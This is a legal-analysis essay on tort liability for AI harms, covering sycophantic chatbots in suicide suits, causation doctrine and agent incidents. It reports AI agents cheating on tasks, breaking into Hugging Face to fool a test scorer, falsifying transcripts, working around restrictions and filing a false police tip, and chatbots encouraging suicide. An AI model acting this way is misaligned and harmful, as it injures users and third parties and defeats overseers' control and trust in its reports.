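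The award also depends on p, the chance of disaster. If one expert estimates it at 1 in 1,000,000 and another at 1 in 10,000, the award is either $250 million or $25 billion. And if anybody could estimate p well enough to calculate the award, a legislature could charge developers for the risk before any accident happened. Weil also suggests a similar approach, which would require developers to buy more liability insurance as their systems' dangerous abilities increase. Developers would then have to persuade an insurer to cover them before they could train or release a system.

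Weil concedes that his scheme would work poorly if developers expected few small accidents before a large one. He also warns that companies might work hard to eliminate small accidents without making a disaster much less likely, which is why s matters. An AI that behaved well until it was powerful enough to take control would cause no earlier accidents, so the scheme would do little about the form of hidden misalignment that worries people most.

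### The case against strict liability

Ramakrishnan's main objection is that a strictly liable developer pays for all the harm its model does but receives only a small part of the benefit. Suppose a chatbot answers a million questions about safe doses of a common painkiller. The answers prevent 20 accidental deaths, but one user uses them to kill himself. Under strict liability, the company may owe millions of dollars for that death and gets nothing for the 20 lives saved, so it would do better to make the chatbot refuse such questions. Under negligence, a jury could find that answering them was reasonable.

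Weil answers that governments should subsidise AI whose benefits go mostly to other people. A general subsidy doesn't solve the painkiller problem, because the company would still save money by refusing to answer the questions. Only a payment for each useful but risky kind of answer would change its decision, and no government is likely to administer such payments. Ramakrishnan is persuasive on this point. A court could limit strict liability to especially dangerous abilities, but it would then have to decide which ones qualify. The ability to attack a power grid without human help presumably would. Ramakrishnan asks about the ability to find flaws in sophisticated code, which defenders need as much as attackers do.

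Ramakrishnan's objection is much weaker when the model clearly malfunctions, since nobody benefits from a chatbot that urges a child to kill himself. He accepts this and is open to a narrow form of strict liability for egregious malfunctions.

He also argues that strict liability is a poor deterrent when the harm could exceed everything the company owns. Suppose a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. Each has a 1% chance of disaster, but the disaster would cost $1 trillion in one case and $5 trillion in the other. Under strict liability, a disaster would bankrupt the company either way, so it will choose whichever release is more profitable. Under negligence, but not strict liability, the company's lawyers can tell its executives that good safety practices may save the company, because the safer release might persuade a jury that the company had been careful.

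The same logic applies to his developer with $5 billion in assets. Under strict liability, the advanced safety regime would no longer free it from damages. That regime would cost it $75 million in total and the basic one $60 million, so it would choose the basic one. Weil's punitive damages are meant to solve this problem by charging the company while it can still pay, though a $25 billion award would bankrupt this developer too.

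The last objection is that strict liability gives plaintiffs less reason to investigate. A plaintiff who has to prove carelessness will look into what the company tested and what its staff warned about, and the publicity can hurt the company more than the damages do. Ramakrishnan himself doubts that this matters much, because plaintiffs will still want evidence of misconduct to win punitive damages. Under Weil's scheme, executives would also soon stop publishing their companies' estimates of p, because those estimates would be the most natural evidence of what the companies owed. A company that wrote down 1 in 10,000 could pay 100 times as much as one that wrote down 1 in a million.

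### Whether a chatbot is a product

Products liability is the more practical route, and plaintiffs already use it. A business that sells a defective product is liable if the defect injures somebody. Suppliers of services are usually liable only for negligence, so the chatbot-harm claim depends first on whether a chatbot is a product or a service.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* produced the first major ruling. Sewell Setzer III, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. She alleged that the app encouraged dependence, failed to check users' ages and presented its characters as real people. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the suit. She treated the app as a product for claims arising from its defects rather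 than from the "ideas or expressions" within it. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

The distinction between an app and its ideas comes from cases about books. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on a mushroom encyclopedia, ate what they had picked and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that products liability covers a book's paper and binding but not its ideas. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, and suggested that software might be like the charts. A missing age check is clearly a feature of the app. A message calling a boy's plan beautiful looks more like an idea, but the company's training helped produce it, and no author chose to write it. Judge Conway did not have to decide how far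 a plaintiff can base a claim on the words themselves.

No higher court will resolve that question in *Garcia*, because Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the case and four related ones filed in Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York. Elsewhere the law is unsettled. Ramakrishnan reports that a Missouri appeals court held that the Lyft ride-hailing app is a product, while two California trial judges, one federal and one state, disagreed with each other in 2023 about social media. The federal judge treated some design features as products. The state judge held that the platforms were not products but let negligence claims continue.

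Even if models are products, products liability covers only those that somebody sells or distributes. A company that tests an agent internally hasn't distributed it, so products liability doesn't help the victim if that agent escapes and causes harm. Ramakrishnan points out that it also excludes stolen models and probably models released for free without a commercial motive. Courts could extend it to free releases, but every distributor of a defective product is normally liable, so a hobbyist who put a defective free model into a small app might then have to pay damages too.

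### Sycophancy as a design defect

A product can be defective because of a mistake in making one item, a poor warning or a bad design. The chatbot suits are mainly about design and warnings. Courts use two main tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in normal use. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits when compared with a safer alternative.

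States differ on what each side must prove. The Restatement (Third) on products liability requires the plaintiff to show a reasonable alternative design, except for products so dangerous and useless that nobody should sell them. Florida's Supreme Court rejected that requirement in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015). California's rule favors plaintiffs even more. Once they prove that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm, the defendant must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury then considers how serious and likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, how much that design would have cost, and how much less useful it would have made the product.

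Sycophancy fits this law better than most AI failures do because it results partly from developers' choices. Developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. Developers also write a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and can use it to tell the model to please the user or to challenge dangerous beliefs. A plaintiff can therefore point to a choice, describe a different one and argue that the first made the chatbot agree with a suicidal or delusional person. This partly answers an objection from Ramakrishnan, who argues that developers discover much of a model's behaviour through training rather than designing it. On that view, it makes little sense to ask a jury about "an alternative design" when the real complaint is poor testing.

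OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 is a good example for plaintiffs. The update had made the model, which ran ChatGPT at the time, too flattering, and OpenAI said it had relied too much on users' short-term feedback. The update came out about two weeks after Adam Raine died, so it can't have caused his death. But the episode shows that a developer's choices can make a model more or less sycophantic within days, and that OpenAI had a less flattering version available.

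In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents plead strict liability for defective design and inadequate warnings, as well as negligence. They allege that OpenAI built features to make users dependent, including memory of past conversations, human-like displays of empathy and constant agreement. OpenAI denies liability. A jury applying the consumer-expectations test might find the case fairly easy, because ordinary users may expect some flattery from a chatbot but not help with suicide. OpenAI would probably argue that a chatbot is too complex for that test, which California's Supreme Court restricted in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) to products whose safety consumers can judge from everyday experience. Under either test, it could also dispute causation by arguing that suicide was the user's own act.

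Many similar suits have followed:

- On November 6, 2025, plaintiffs filed seven suits against OpenAI in California state courts. A month later the estate of a woman killed by her son sued, alleging that ChatGPT had confirmed his delusions about her. According to Ramakrishnan, that complaint also alleges that Microsoft approved GPT-4o's release knowing that OpenAI had cut its safety testing short.
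- A mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's suicide, as CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes.
- A man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the manic thinking that preceded his suicide attempt, according to Carroll (2026), in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*.
- In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits in San Francisco, one of them over the death of a fifteen-year-old.

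*Raine* and most of these suits appeared to still be pending in early December 2026, without a verdict on whether sycophancy is a defect.

The suit in Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* may be harder for the plaintiffs. Parents allege that the chatbot designed a schedule for their daughter to come off the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive. If the schedule was obviously dangerous, it resembles a malfunction. But if it was a plausible answer that turned out to be wrong, the case raises Ramakrishnan's concern about useful medical advice. A jury weighing risks and benefits would then have to count the patients such advice helps.

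### Using test scores to prove a safer design

A plaintiff who has to show a safer alternative could point to a competitor's model. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one case, an agent meant to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

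The gap would make it hard for a developer to argue that frequent cheating is unavoidable. A comparison within one company may be more useful in court, because a developer can say it doesn't know how its competitors train their models. Google's own Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. Google could reply that Neon is a newer model. The plaintiff would need evidence beyond the scores that the safer design was feasible when Google sold the older model, and that it would not have made that model much slower, more expensive or less capable.

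The cheating rates are also averages over 25 scenarios. A model that always cheats in 15 scenarios and never in the other ten scores 60%, so the plaintiff needs the results for tasks like the one that caused the injury. A low score doesn't make a model safe, since an agent that cheats in 0.8% of a million tasks cheats 8,000 times. The true rates may be higher. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, treats its own figures for cheating as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases.

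Behaviour can also change sharply with the setting. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Vaid ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and when the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% copied it. A test of single agents could make a model look much safer than it is in a team. Developers and plaintiffs might both use this finding to dispute test scores that hurt their case.

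The best evidence of an alternative design would come from a test that changes one thing about the same model. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models a set of hacking problems with and without instructions not to cheat. The strictest instructions reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Adding a few sentences to a prompt costs almost nothing, so a developer would struggle to justify leaving them out. But the instructions made four models cheat more, so the plaintiff would need results for the model at issue.

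None of these figures measures what happened to Adam Raine. Training that rewards the wrong thing may lead an agent to delete files to complete a task and a chatbot to agree with a suicidal boy, but a low rate of one behavior doesn't prove a low rate of the other. Gray Swan has a separate sycophancy test, on which Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0%. That kind of test would be more relevant, especially if it covered long conversations with vulnerable users.

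### The European Union's new directive

The EU has answered several of these questions by statute. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, so models sold earlier remain under the 1985 rules. The new directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. According to its preamble, information is not a product, so European courts may face a version of the problem in *Winter*.

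A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider the product's ability to keep learning after its release and the needs of the group it is meant for. A claimant can recover for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, which would help some users whom a chatbot had driven into delusions. Claimants can't recover for damage to property they use exclusively for work. Only individuals can claim, so a company whose systems an AI agent broke into would have to rely on other law.

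The directive's rules on proof matter at least as much. A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. American plaintiffs already have discovery, but in much of Europe this is a large change. The court must presume the product was defective if the company disobeys a disclosure order, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in foreseeable use. The last presumption resembles the malfunction rule that Ramakrishnan wants American judges to adopt, except that his rule would let juries infer carelessness, and the directive doesn't require carelessness at all.

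The court also presumes causation if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind such a defect typically causes. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or causation, even after disclosure, the court presumes either one once the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

Under one provision, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so the Gray Swan figures would be less useful to claimants. The 62.8% score could still help show what level of safety people are entitled to expect, but Astra's 0.8% would not prove a defect by itself.

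A company can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product. Countries may restrict this defence in some circumstances. The defence would matter most if a hidden disposition in a model caused an injury. The developer would have to prove that the best methods known to science, not just its own tests, would have missed the disposition. That would be hard if an outside researcher had already published a way to find it.

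## Proving that the AI caused the harm

The plaintiff has to prove that the developer's fault, such as testing an agent carelessly or selling a defective chatbot, was a but-for cause of the injury, so the developer owes nothing if the injury would have happened anyway. The fault need not be the only cause. If a depressed man kills himself after a chatbot encourages his plan, his illness and the chatbot's encouragement may both be but-for causes of his death.

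A pedestrian hit by a car doesn't need a study to prove that cars can break legs. With less familiar dangers, courts ask first whether this kind of thing can cause this kind of harm at all (general causation), and then whether it did so in the plaintiff's case (specific causation). Judges developed the distinction in suits over drugs and chemicals, because a cancer or a birth defect often looks the same whatever caused it. Psychosis and suicide raise the same difficulty, since both were common long before chatbots.

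### The doubling of risk

Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 people develop a disease without taking a certain drug, and 15 in every 10,000 develop it after taking the drug. The drug accounts for 5 of those 15 cases, but nobody can tell which 5. Without further evidence, there is a 5 in 15 chance, or 33%, that the drug caused any particular patient's illness. The relative risk, RR, is the rate among people who took the drug divided by the rate among people who didn't, which is 1.5 here. In general,

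probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

If a drug doubles the risk of an illness, the probability that it caused the illness in a patient who took it is 50%, and if it triples the risk, the probability is 67%. A plaintiff who has only statistics must therefore show that the drug more than doubled the risk to prove that it more likely than not caused the illness. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1995), two families blamed a morning-sickness drug for their children's birth defects. The Ninth Circuit ruled against them partly because their experts could not show that the drug had more than doubled the risk. Other courts treat doubling only as a guide, because facts about the individual can raise or lower the probability.

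The formula assumes that the two groups are otherwise alike, which is doubtful for chatbot users. Suppose chatbots have no effect on suicide, depressed people kill themselves at ten times the usual rate, and 30% of heavy chatbot users are depressed, compared with 10% of everyone else. Heavy users would then have a relative risk of 1.95, and a researcher who failed to account for depression would wrongly find that chatbots almost double the risk of suicide.

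The formula also assumes that the exposure never prevents the harm. Suppose 100 users would have killed themselves without a chatbot. The chatbot saves 30 of them and drives 20 other people to suicide, so 90 people die. The relative risk is 0.9, and the formula gives a negative number, even though the chatbot caused 20 of the 90 deaths. A developer's claim that its product saves lives overall could therefore be true even if the product caused a particular death.

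### What the studies of chatbots can support

Counting deaths among users does little to prove that a chatbot caused them. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users in October 2025. At the worldwide suicide rate of about 9 per 100,000 people a year, about 72,000 people in a group that size would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. OpenAI estimated that month that about 0.07% of users (560,000 people) showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and that about 0.15% (1.2 million) had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. These estimates don't measure how often the chatbot helped or harmed those users, only how often it could have.

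Clinical records come closer to showing harm. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026), in *Potentially Harmful Consequences of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbot Use Among Patients With Mental Illness*, searched the records of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients. They found 38 whose chatbot use appeared harmful, most often because it made delusions worse. This is some evidence that chatbots can aggravate an existing illness. But the search could find only what patients had mentioned and staff had recorded. The study also had no comparison group, so it cannot be used to calculate a relative risk.

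An experiment can avoid comparing unlike groups by assigning people at random. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation for four weeks. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it. However, participants largely chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have talked to it more. The experiment measured loneliness rather than psychosis or suicide, which are too rare to study in a group of that size.

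A plaintiff may be able to prove general causation without a relative risk. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a naval hospital's pharmacy gave a woman twice the maximum dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. Hardly anyone had ever taken that much, so no one had studied the drug's effects at that dose. The Second Circuit still upheld a judgment for her husband, whose experts relied on the timing of her symptoms and on similar diseases caused by other drugs.

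Chatbot cases also usually have a transcript, whereas a drug leaves no record of what it did to a particular cell. The plaintiff can use the transcript to define the exposure more narrowly, as months of encouragement to die rather than use of ChatGPT. The relative risk for that narrower group could be far above 2, though nobody has measured it. The transcript may also show that the user was hesitating until the chatbot reassured him.

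The defendant will look for other causes. Ramakrishnan notes that OpenAI's answer in *Raine* alleges a pre-existing mental illness. Such an illness doesn't defeat the claim by itself, since it can make a person more vulnerable to encouragement. Causation depends on whether the boy would have died when he did without the chatbot's involvement. His parents can cite the messages as evidence, and OpenAI can respond with any signs of danger that came before them.

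### Connecting the injury to the carelessness

In a negligence case, the plaintiff must prove that the developer's carelessness caused the death, not only that the chatbot did. Suppose a developer skips a round of safety tests and its model then gives a user dangerous advice. The user has to show that the tests would have revealed the problem and that the developer would then have fixed the model or kept it off the market. Weil argues that this requirement will make it hard to hold developers liable, because nobody can trace the connection between the carelessness and the harm through the model's inner workings.

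Ramakrishnan replies that courts have often relaxed the burden of proof when it would shut out a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. If a company fails to warn about a danger, for instance, many courts presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. Judge Guido Calabresi went further in *Zuchowicz*. He wrote that when an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a captain chose not to search for a sailor who might have fallen overboard more than five hours earlier. Nobody could show that a search would have saved him, but the court awarded full damages.

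These cases support Ramakrishnan's prediction that strong evidence of carelessness will get a plaintiff some leniency on causation. They help a plaintiff most when the missing precaution was meant to prevent the kind of harm that happened. After a user's suicide, a developer that had switched off its suicide safeguards would have trouble arguing that they might not have worked, while one that had skipped a general test of its model's honesty could argue more plausibly that the test had little to do with the death. This leniency is up to the judge, so a plaintiff can't count on it.

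### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability on a set of problems called ExploitGym. OpenAI had intentionally reduced the models' safeguards for the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

OpenAI invited two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study transcripts from the week the agents attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes what they found. The agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They already had a way to produce answers without solving the problems as intended, but they expected the scorer to notice. Early accounts had said that the agents wanted to steal the answers. About 1,200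 agents communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

According to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, most of which failed. A plaintiff can match that record, in time order, with OpenAI's transcripts of what the agents did and why. The plaintiff doesn't need to show a relative risk, because nobody has to estimate how many such break-ins would have happened without the agents. The event also settles general causation, because it shows that agents can break into a company's systems.

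Redwood Research reports that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale, so a court would want to check OpenAI's records against Hugging Face's. But errors in some transcripts would hardly affect the main finding, because OpenAI has publicly accepted that its models were responsible.

OpenAI ran all 700 agents, so it doesn't help the company that no single agent may have been a but-for cause of the harm. If any one had stopped, the others would presumably have carried on. The but-for test would be a problem if agents from two companies joined the same attack and either group could have succeeded alone. Courts have long held both defendants liable in such cases, as when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed.

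Causation was easy to prove here partly because OpenAI came forward. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack but did not know for another five days whose models were responsible. Bailey (2026) writes in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* that the frontier AI laws of California, Illinois and New York would not have required a report of the incident. If a company did not come forward, the victim of its agent might have thousands of logged actions but not know whom to sue.

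### What loss counts and what care was missing

Cameron reports in *The five-day gap* that after the attack, Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its credentials and hired outside forensic specialists. In an ordinary negligence suit, it might be unable to recover those costs without showing property damage, for the reasons that arose in *Intel v. Hamidi*. Computer-crime statutes make recovery easier. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue for the reasonable cost of responding to an intrusion if their losses reach $5,000 within a year. California's computer-crime law covers the cost of checking whether anyone altered or damaged the system.

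A plaintiff claiming negligence also has to choose a missing precaution and ask what it would have changed. Proper isolation would have prevented the whole attack. It is less certain how much better monitoring would have helped. Forlini reports that an internal alert on July 19 led OpenAI to discover its responsibility the next day, about a week after the attack ended. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. But the agents gained extensive access to Hugging Face in under 13 hours, according to a complaint quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). An alert that took a day to reach somebody would therefore have shortened the attack without preventing the break-in.

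The same complaint alleges that OpenAI took a compromised part of its test system offline on July 5 and resumed the tests on July 7, shortly before the attack. If that is right, the plaintiff can argue that a longer pause would have prevented the harm, which is a more direct link to carelessness than the lack of a hypothetical better monitoring system. OpenAI could reply that it reasonably thought it had fixed the problem.

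OpenAI may also have had a warning from the test itself. The ExploitGym paper, which OpenAI employees co-wrote, appeared in May and reported that agents looked for weaknesses outside their assigned targets. GPT-5.5 reached the goal in 210 problems, but in 90 of them it did not use the intended weakness, according to *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, a commentator's essay. This is good evidence that agents would stray from the task, but weaker evidence that they would leave the test environment and attack another company. OpenAI's later investigation found that its agents behaved worst when they had a lot of computing time and a task that might be impossible, which suggests another precaution for future tests.

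### Whether the agent's independence is a defence

Under California Civil Code section 1714.46, in force since January 2026, when a plaintiff alleges that AI caused harm, a defendant that developed, modified or used the AI cannot claim as a defense that it "autonomously caused the harm". Without this law, a developer might argue that an agent's own decision breaks the chain of causation, as a stranger's crime sometimes does. OpenAI, for example, never told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

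Under the section, the defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability and blame other people. OpenAI could argue that Hugging Face's security was poor or that the maker of some faulty software shares the blame. In a chatbot case, it could argue that the user acted on their own, but not that ChatGPT did. The plaintiff must still prove carelessness and every other element of the claim.

This matters most for claims under computer-crime laws, which require a guilty state of mind. The federal Act covers a person who "intentionally accesses" a protected computer without authorisation. In *AI Gone Rogue*, a note for their law firm's clients, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) point to a provision that applies when someone intentionally gains such access and recklessly causes damage. They argue that a company might meet that standard by disabling a model's safeguards and testing its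 hacking ability while the model has some connection to the outside world.

Recklessness is enough for the damage, but the access has to be intentional, and OpenAI was trying to keep its agents contained. The two precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite do not cover unintended access. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a graduate student released a program that did more damage than he expected, but he meant it to enter other people's computers. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a carmaker allegedly damaged owners' equipment with a software update that it had deliberately sent. A plaintiff would have to persuade a court to treat the agents' intentions as OpenAI's, or prove that OpenAI employees knew what was happening and let it continue.

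No court has decided how to measure intent when an AI agent breaks into a computer by itself. On August 5, 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that Amazon would probably lose its claim that Perplexity's AI agents violated the Act by entering customers' accounts. But those agents were acting for human users, as Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* points out. English law may have a similar gap. *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, notes that Britain's computer misuse statute dates from 1990 and asks whether it should be an offence to release a dangerous system recklessly or negligently.

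### Who has sued

Hugging Face, the most obvious plaintiff, had not sued by the autumn of 2026, and its chief executive had said that he had no plans to. Two others have:

- Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, filed the complaint about the July 7 restart on September 29. It alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer-crime law, and that employees or officers caused the access knowingly or through wilful blindness, according to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. It wants an injunction rather than damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".
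- California's attorney general sued on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices it challenges, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

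Both suits still appeared to be pending in early December. LASST has an unusual causation problem because it has to show an injury of its own. It says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public about the attack instead of doing other work. OpenAI can answer that LASST chose to spend its time that way. The state's attorney general can sue on behalf of the public without having lost anything, but the state must still connect OpenAI's practices to the danger it calls a public nuisance.

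### Anthropic's incidents and the false tip

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests. In July, Anthropic announced that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations after a configuration mistake left test environments connected to the internet. Two of the three had not noticed, according to Cohen and colleagues, and so could not have sued anyone until Anthropic told them.

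In October, Anthropic (2026) reported further cases, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, of Claude taking unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune (2026) reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* that the police system marked the tip as spam. The police objected to the two-month delay in telling them.

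Factual causation is as clear here as it was at Hugging Face, but there is almost no injury. The city probably couldn't recover for the officers' time, because American courts generally do not award damages for the ordinary cost of public services. If detectives had believed the tip and arrested an innocent man, he would have a serious injury, but Anthropic would blame the detectives. He could reply that a tip line exists to get the police to act.

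### When a person acts in between

Courts call such a decision an intervening act. It breaks the chain of proximate cause only in some cases, and usually not when it is the danger the defendant should have guarded against. If a jailer leaves a cell unlocked, the prisoner's decision to walk out doesn't excuse the jailer.

Suicide used to be a strong defence because courts traditionally treated it as the victim's own independent act, unless the defendant had left the victim unable to resist the impulse or had a special duty to prevent it. Many courts now ask whether suicide was among the risks that made the defendant's conduct careless. It plainly was when a chatbot encourages a suicidal user. The defence is more plausible when a different risk made the conduct careless. If a developer's carelessness leads a chatbot to give a man bad tax advice and he kills himself over the bill, most courts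 would not hold the developer liable for his death.

A user whom a chatbot has deluded may also injure someone else. Watwe's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports on a suit filed in April 2026, in which a woman accuses OpenAI of feeding a stalker's delusion. If the chatbot created the belief that a user acts on, his act looks less like an independent decision and more like a result of the chatbot's output. If he already held the belief, the plaintiff has to show that the chatbot made him more likely to act on it.

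A deliberate criminal acts more independently, but the same principle can apply. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), a man died after someone mailed letters containing anthrax, and his widow alleged that the anthrax came from a government laboratory. Florida's Supreme Court held that a laboratory must take reasonable care to keep such material from thieves who might use it to kill. Ramakrishnan would apply that reasoning to a developer that carelessly lets someone steal a dangerous model.

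But-for cause may be harder to prove in the misuse claim. The developer will say that the attacker could have found the same help elsewhere. Researchers can test this by having people try a harmless version of the task with and without a model. Suppose 10% of novices succeed without it and 25% succeed with it. The relative risk is 2.5, so the formula gives a 60% chance that a successful novice needed the model. For an expert who would have succeeded 80% of the time anyway, the probability is only 20%, even if the model guarantees success. The result also depends on what else was available, because a search engine or a competitor's chatbot may have provided most of the same help. The Tumbler Ridge families, who claim that OpenAI should have called the police, must instead show that a call would probably have prevented the shooting.

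### Exceptions for uncertain causes

Courts have sometimes compensated people who could not meet the ordinary test. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman claimed that a drug her mother took during pregnancy had given her a tumour. Many companies had made the drug to the same formula, and decades later she could not identify which one had made her mother's pills. California's Supreme Court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug. Each would pay according to its market share unless it could prove it had not made the pills.

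The closest AI case to *Sindell* would be an attack by someone using a freely downloadable model that nobody can identify. But dividing liability by market share worked in *Sindell* because the pills were all equally dangerous, and AI models differ greatly in how easily they can be misused. Suppose one model has 80% of the market and another has 20%, but each copy of the second is ten times as likely to be used in an attack. The second model would then be used in about 71% of attacks, but its developer would pay only 20% of the damages. A court could try to divide liability by share of risk instead, but it would need reliable misuse rates for every model. Where the developer keeps logs, the plaintiff can usually identify the model and doesn't need *Sindell*.

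Some states compensate patients for the loss of a chance. In *Herskovits v. Group Health Cooperative* (1983), doctors diagnosed a man's lung cancer late, and his chance of surviving five years fell from 39% to 25%. He would probably have died anyway, so the ordinary rule would give his family nothing. Washington's Supreme Court let the case proceed, and several states now award damages in proportion to the lost chance, which in his case was 14 percentage points.

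That approach would suit a claim that a chatbot failed to direct a user to help that might have saved him. It would also suit a claim that a company should have warned the police, because nobody can be sure what the police would have done. But courts have mostly limited it to medical negligence, where the patient went to the doctor for the very chance that was lost. California's appeals courts have rejected it even in those cases, and most of the suits against OpenAI are in California.

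England has a more generous exception for some diseases. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), several employers had carelessly exposed workers to asbestos, and the workers developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer. Scientists could not determine which employer's asbestos had caused it. The House of Lords held that each employer was liable because it had materially increased the risk. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), the Supreme Court applied the rule to an employer that had increased a woman's risk by only 18%. Her daughter won the case, even though the relative-risk formula would put the probability of causation at about 15%.

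Suppose a man talks to three companies' chatbots about the same delusion, all three encourage it, and he then attacks someone. It may be impossible to prove which chatbot caused the attack. *Fairchild* fits those facts fairly well, but English judges have confined it to a narrow group of cases, mostly about asbestos. American courts also relaxed the rules on causation in asbestos cases, and Ramakrishnan considers this by far the most important example in practice.

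None of these exceptions would resolve the main scientific question about chatbots, which is whether they can cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well. Everyone in *Fairchild* agreed that asbestos causes mesothelioma, but no one could establish whose asbestos was responsible. If a court is not convinced that chatbots can cause psychosis in such people, it has no reason to divide the blame among chatbot companies.

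### Running the model again

A developer that has kept a model can run it again under different conditions, which offers a kind of evidence that no human defendant could provide. If a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug, nobody can repeat that morning with better instructions to see whether she would still make the mistake.

Suppose a chatbot encouraged a suicidal user, and the plaintiff says a better system prompt would have prevented this. An expert gives the same model the same conversation up to the disputed reply and generates 1,000 new replies with each prompt. The original prompt produces 300 replies that encourage the user, and the better one produces 30. The relative risk is 10, so the formula gives a 90% chance that the original prompt made the difference. This is much better evidence than a general comparison of users and non-users, because almost everything except the prompt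 is the same.

The test shows only what the chatbot would have written, so it leaves open what the user would have done. This problem grows with the length of the conversation, because a different reply in January would have changed what the user wrote in February. An expert could use another model to play the user, but the result would then depend on how well that model imitated a person in despair. A test of a single reply is therefore more convincing than a simulation of a six-month conversation.

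An escaped agent is harder to rerun. The expert would need the original model, its tools and a copy of the systems it attacked. With hundreds of agents exchanging messages, a small early difference could change the outcome, so one rerun without a break-in would prove little. The expert would have to repeat the test many times, with and without the precaution, on a network that really was sealed.

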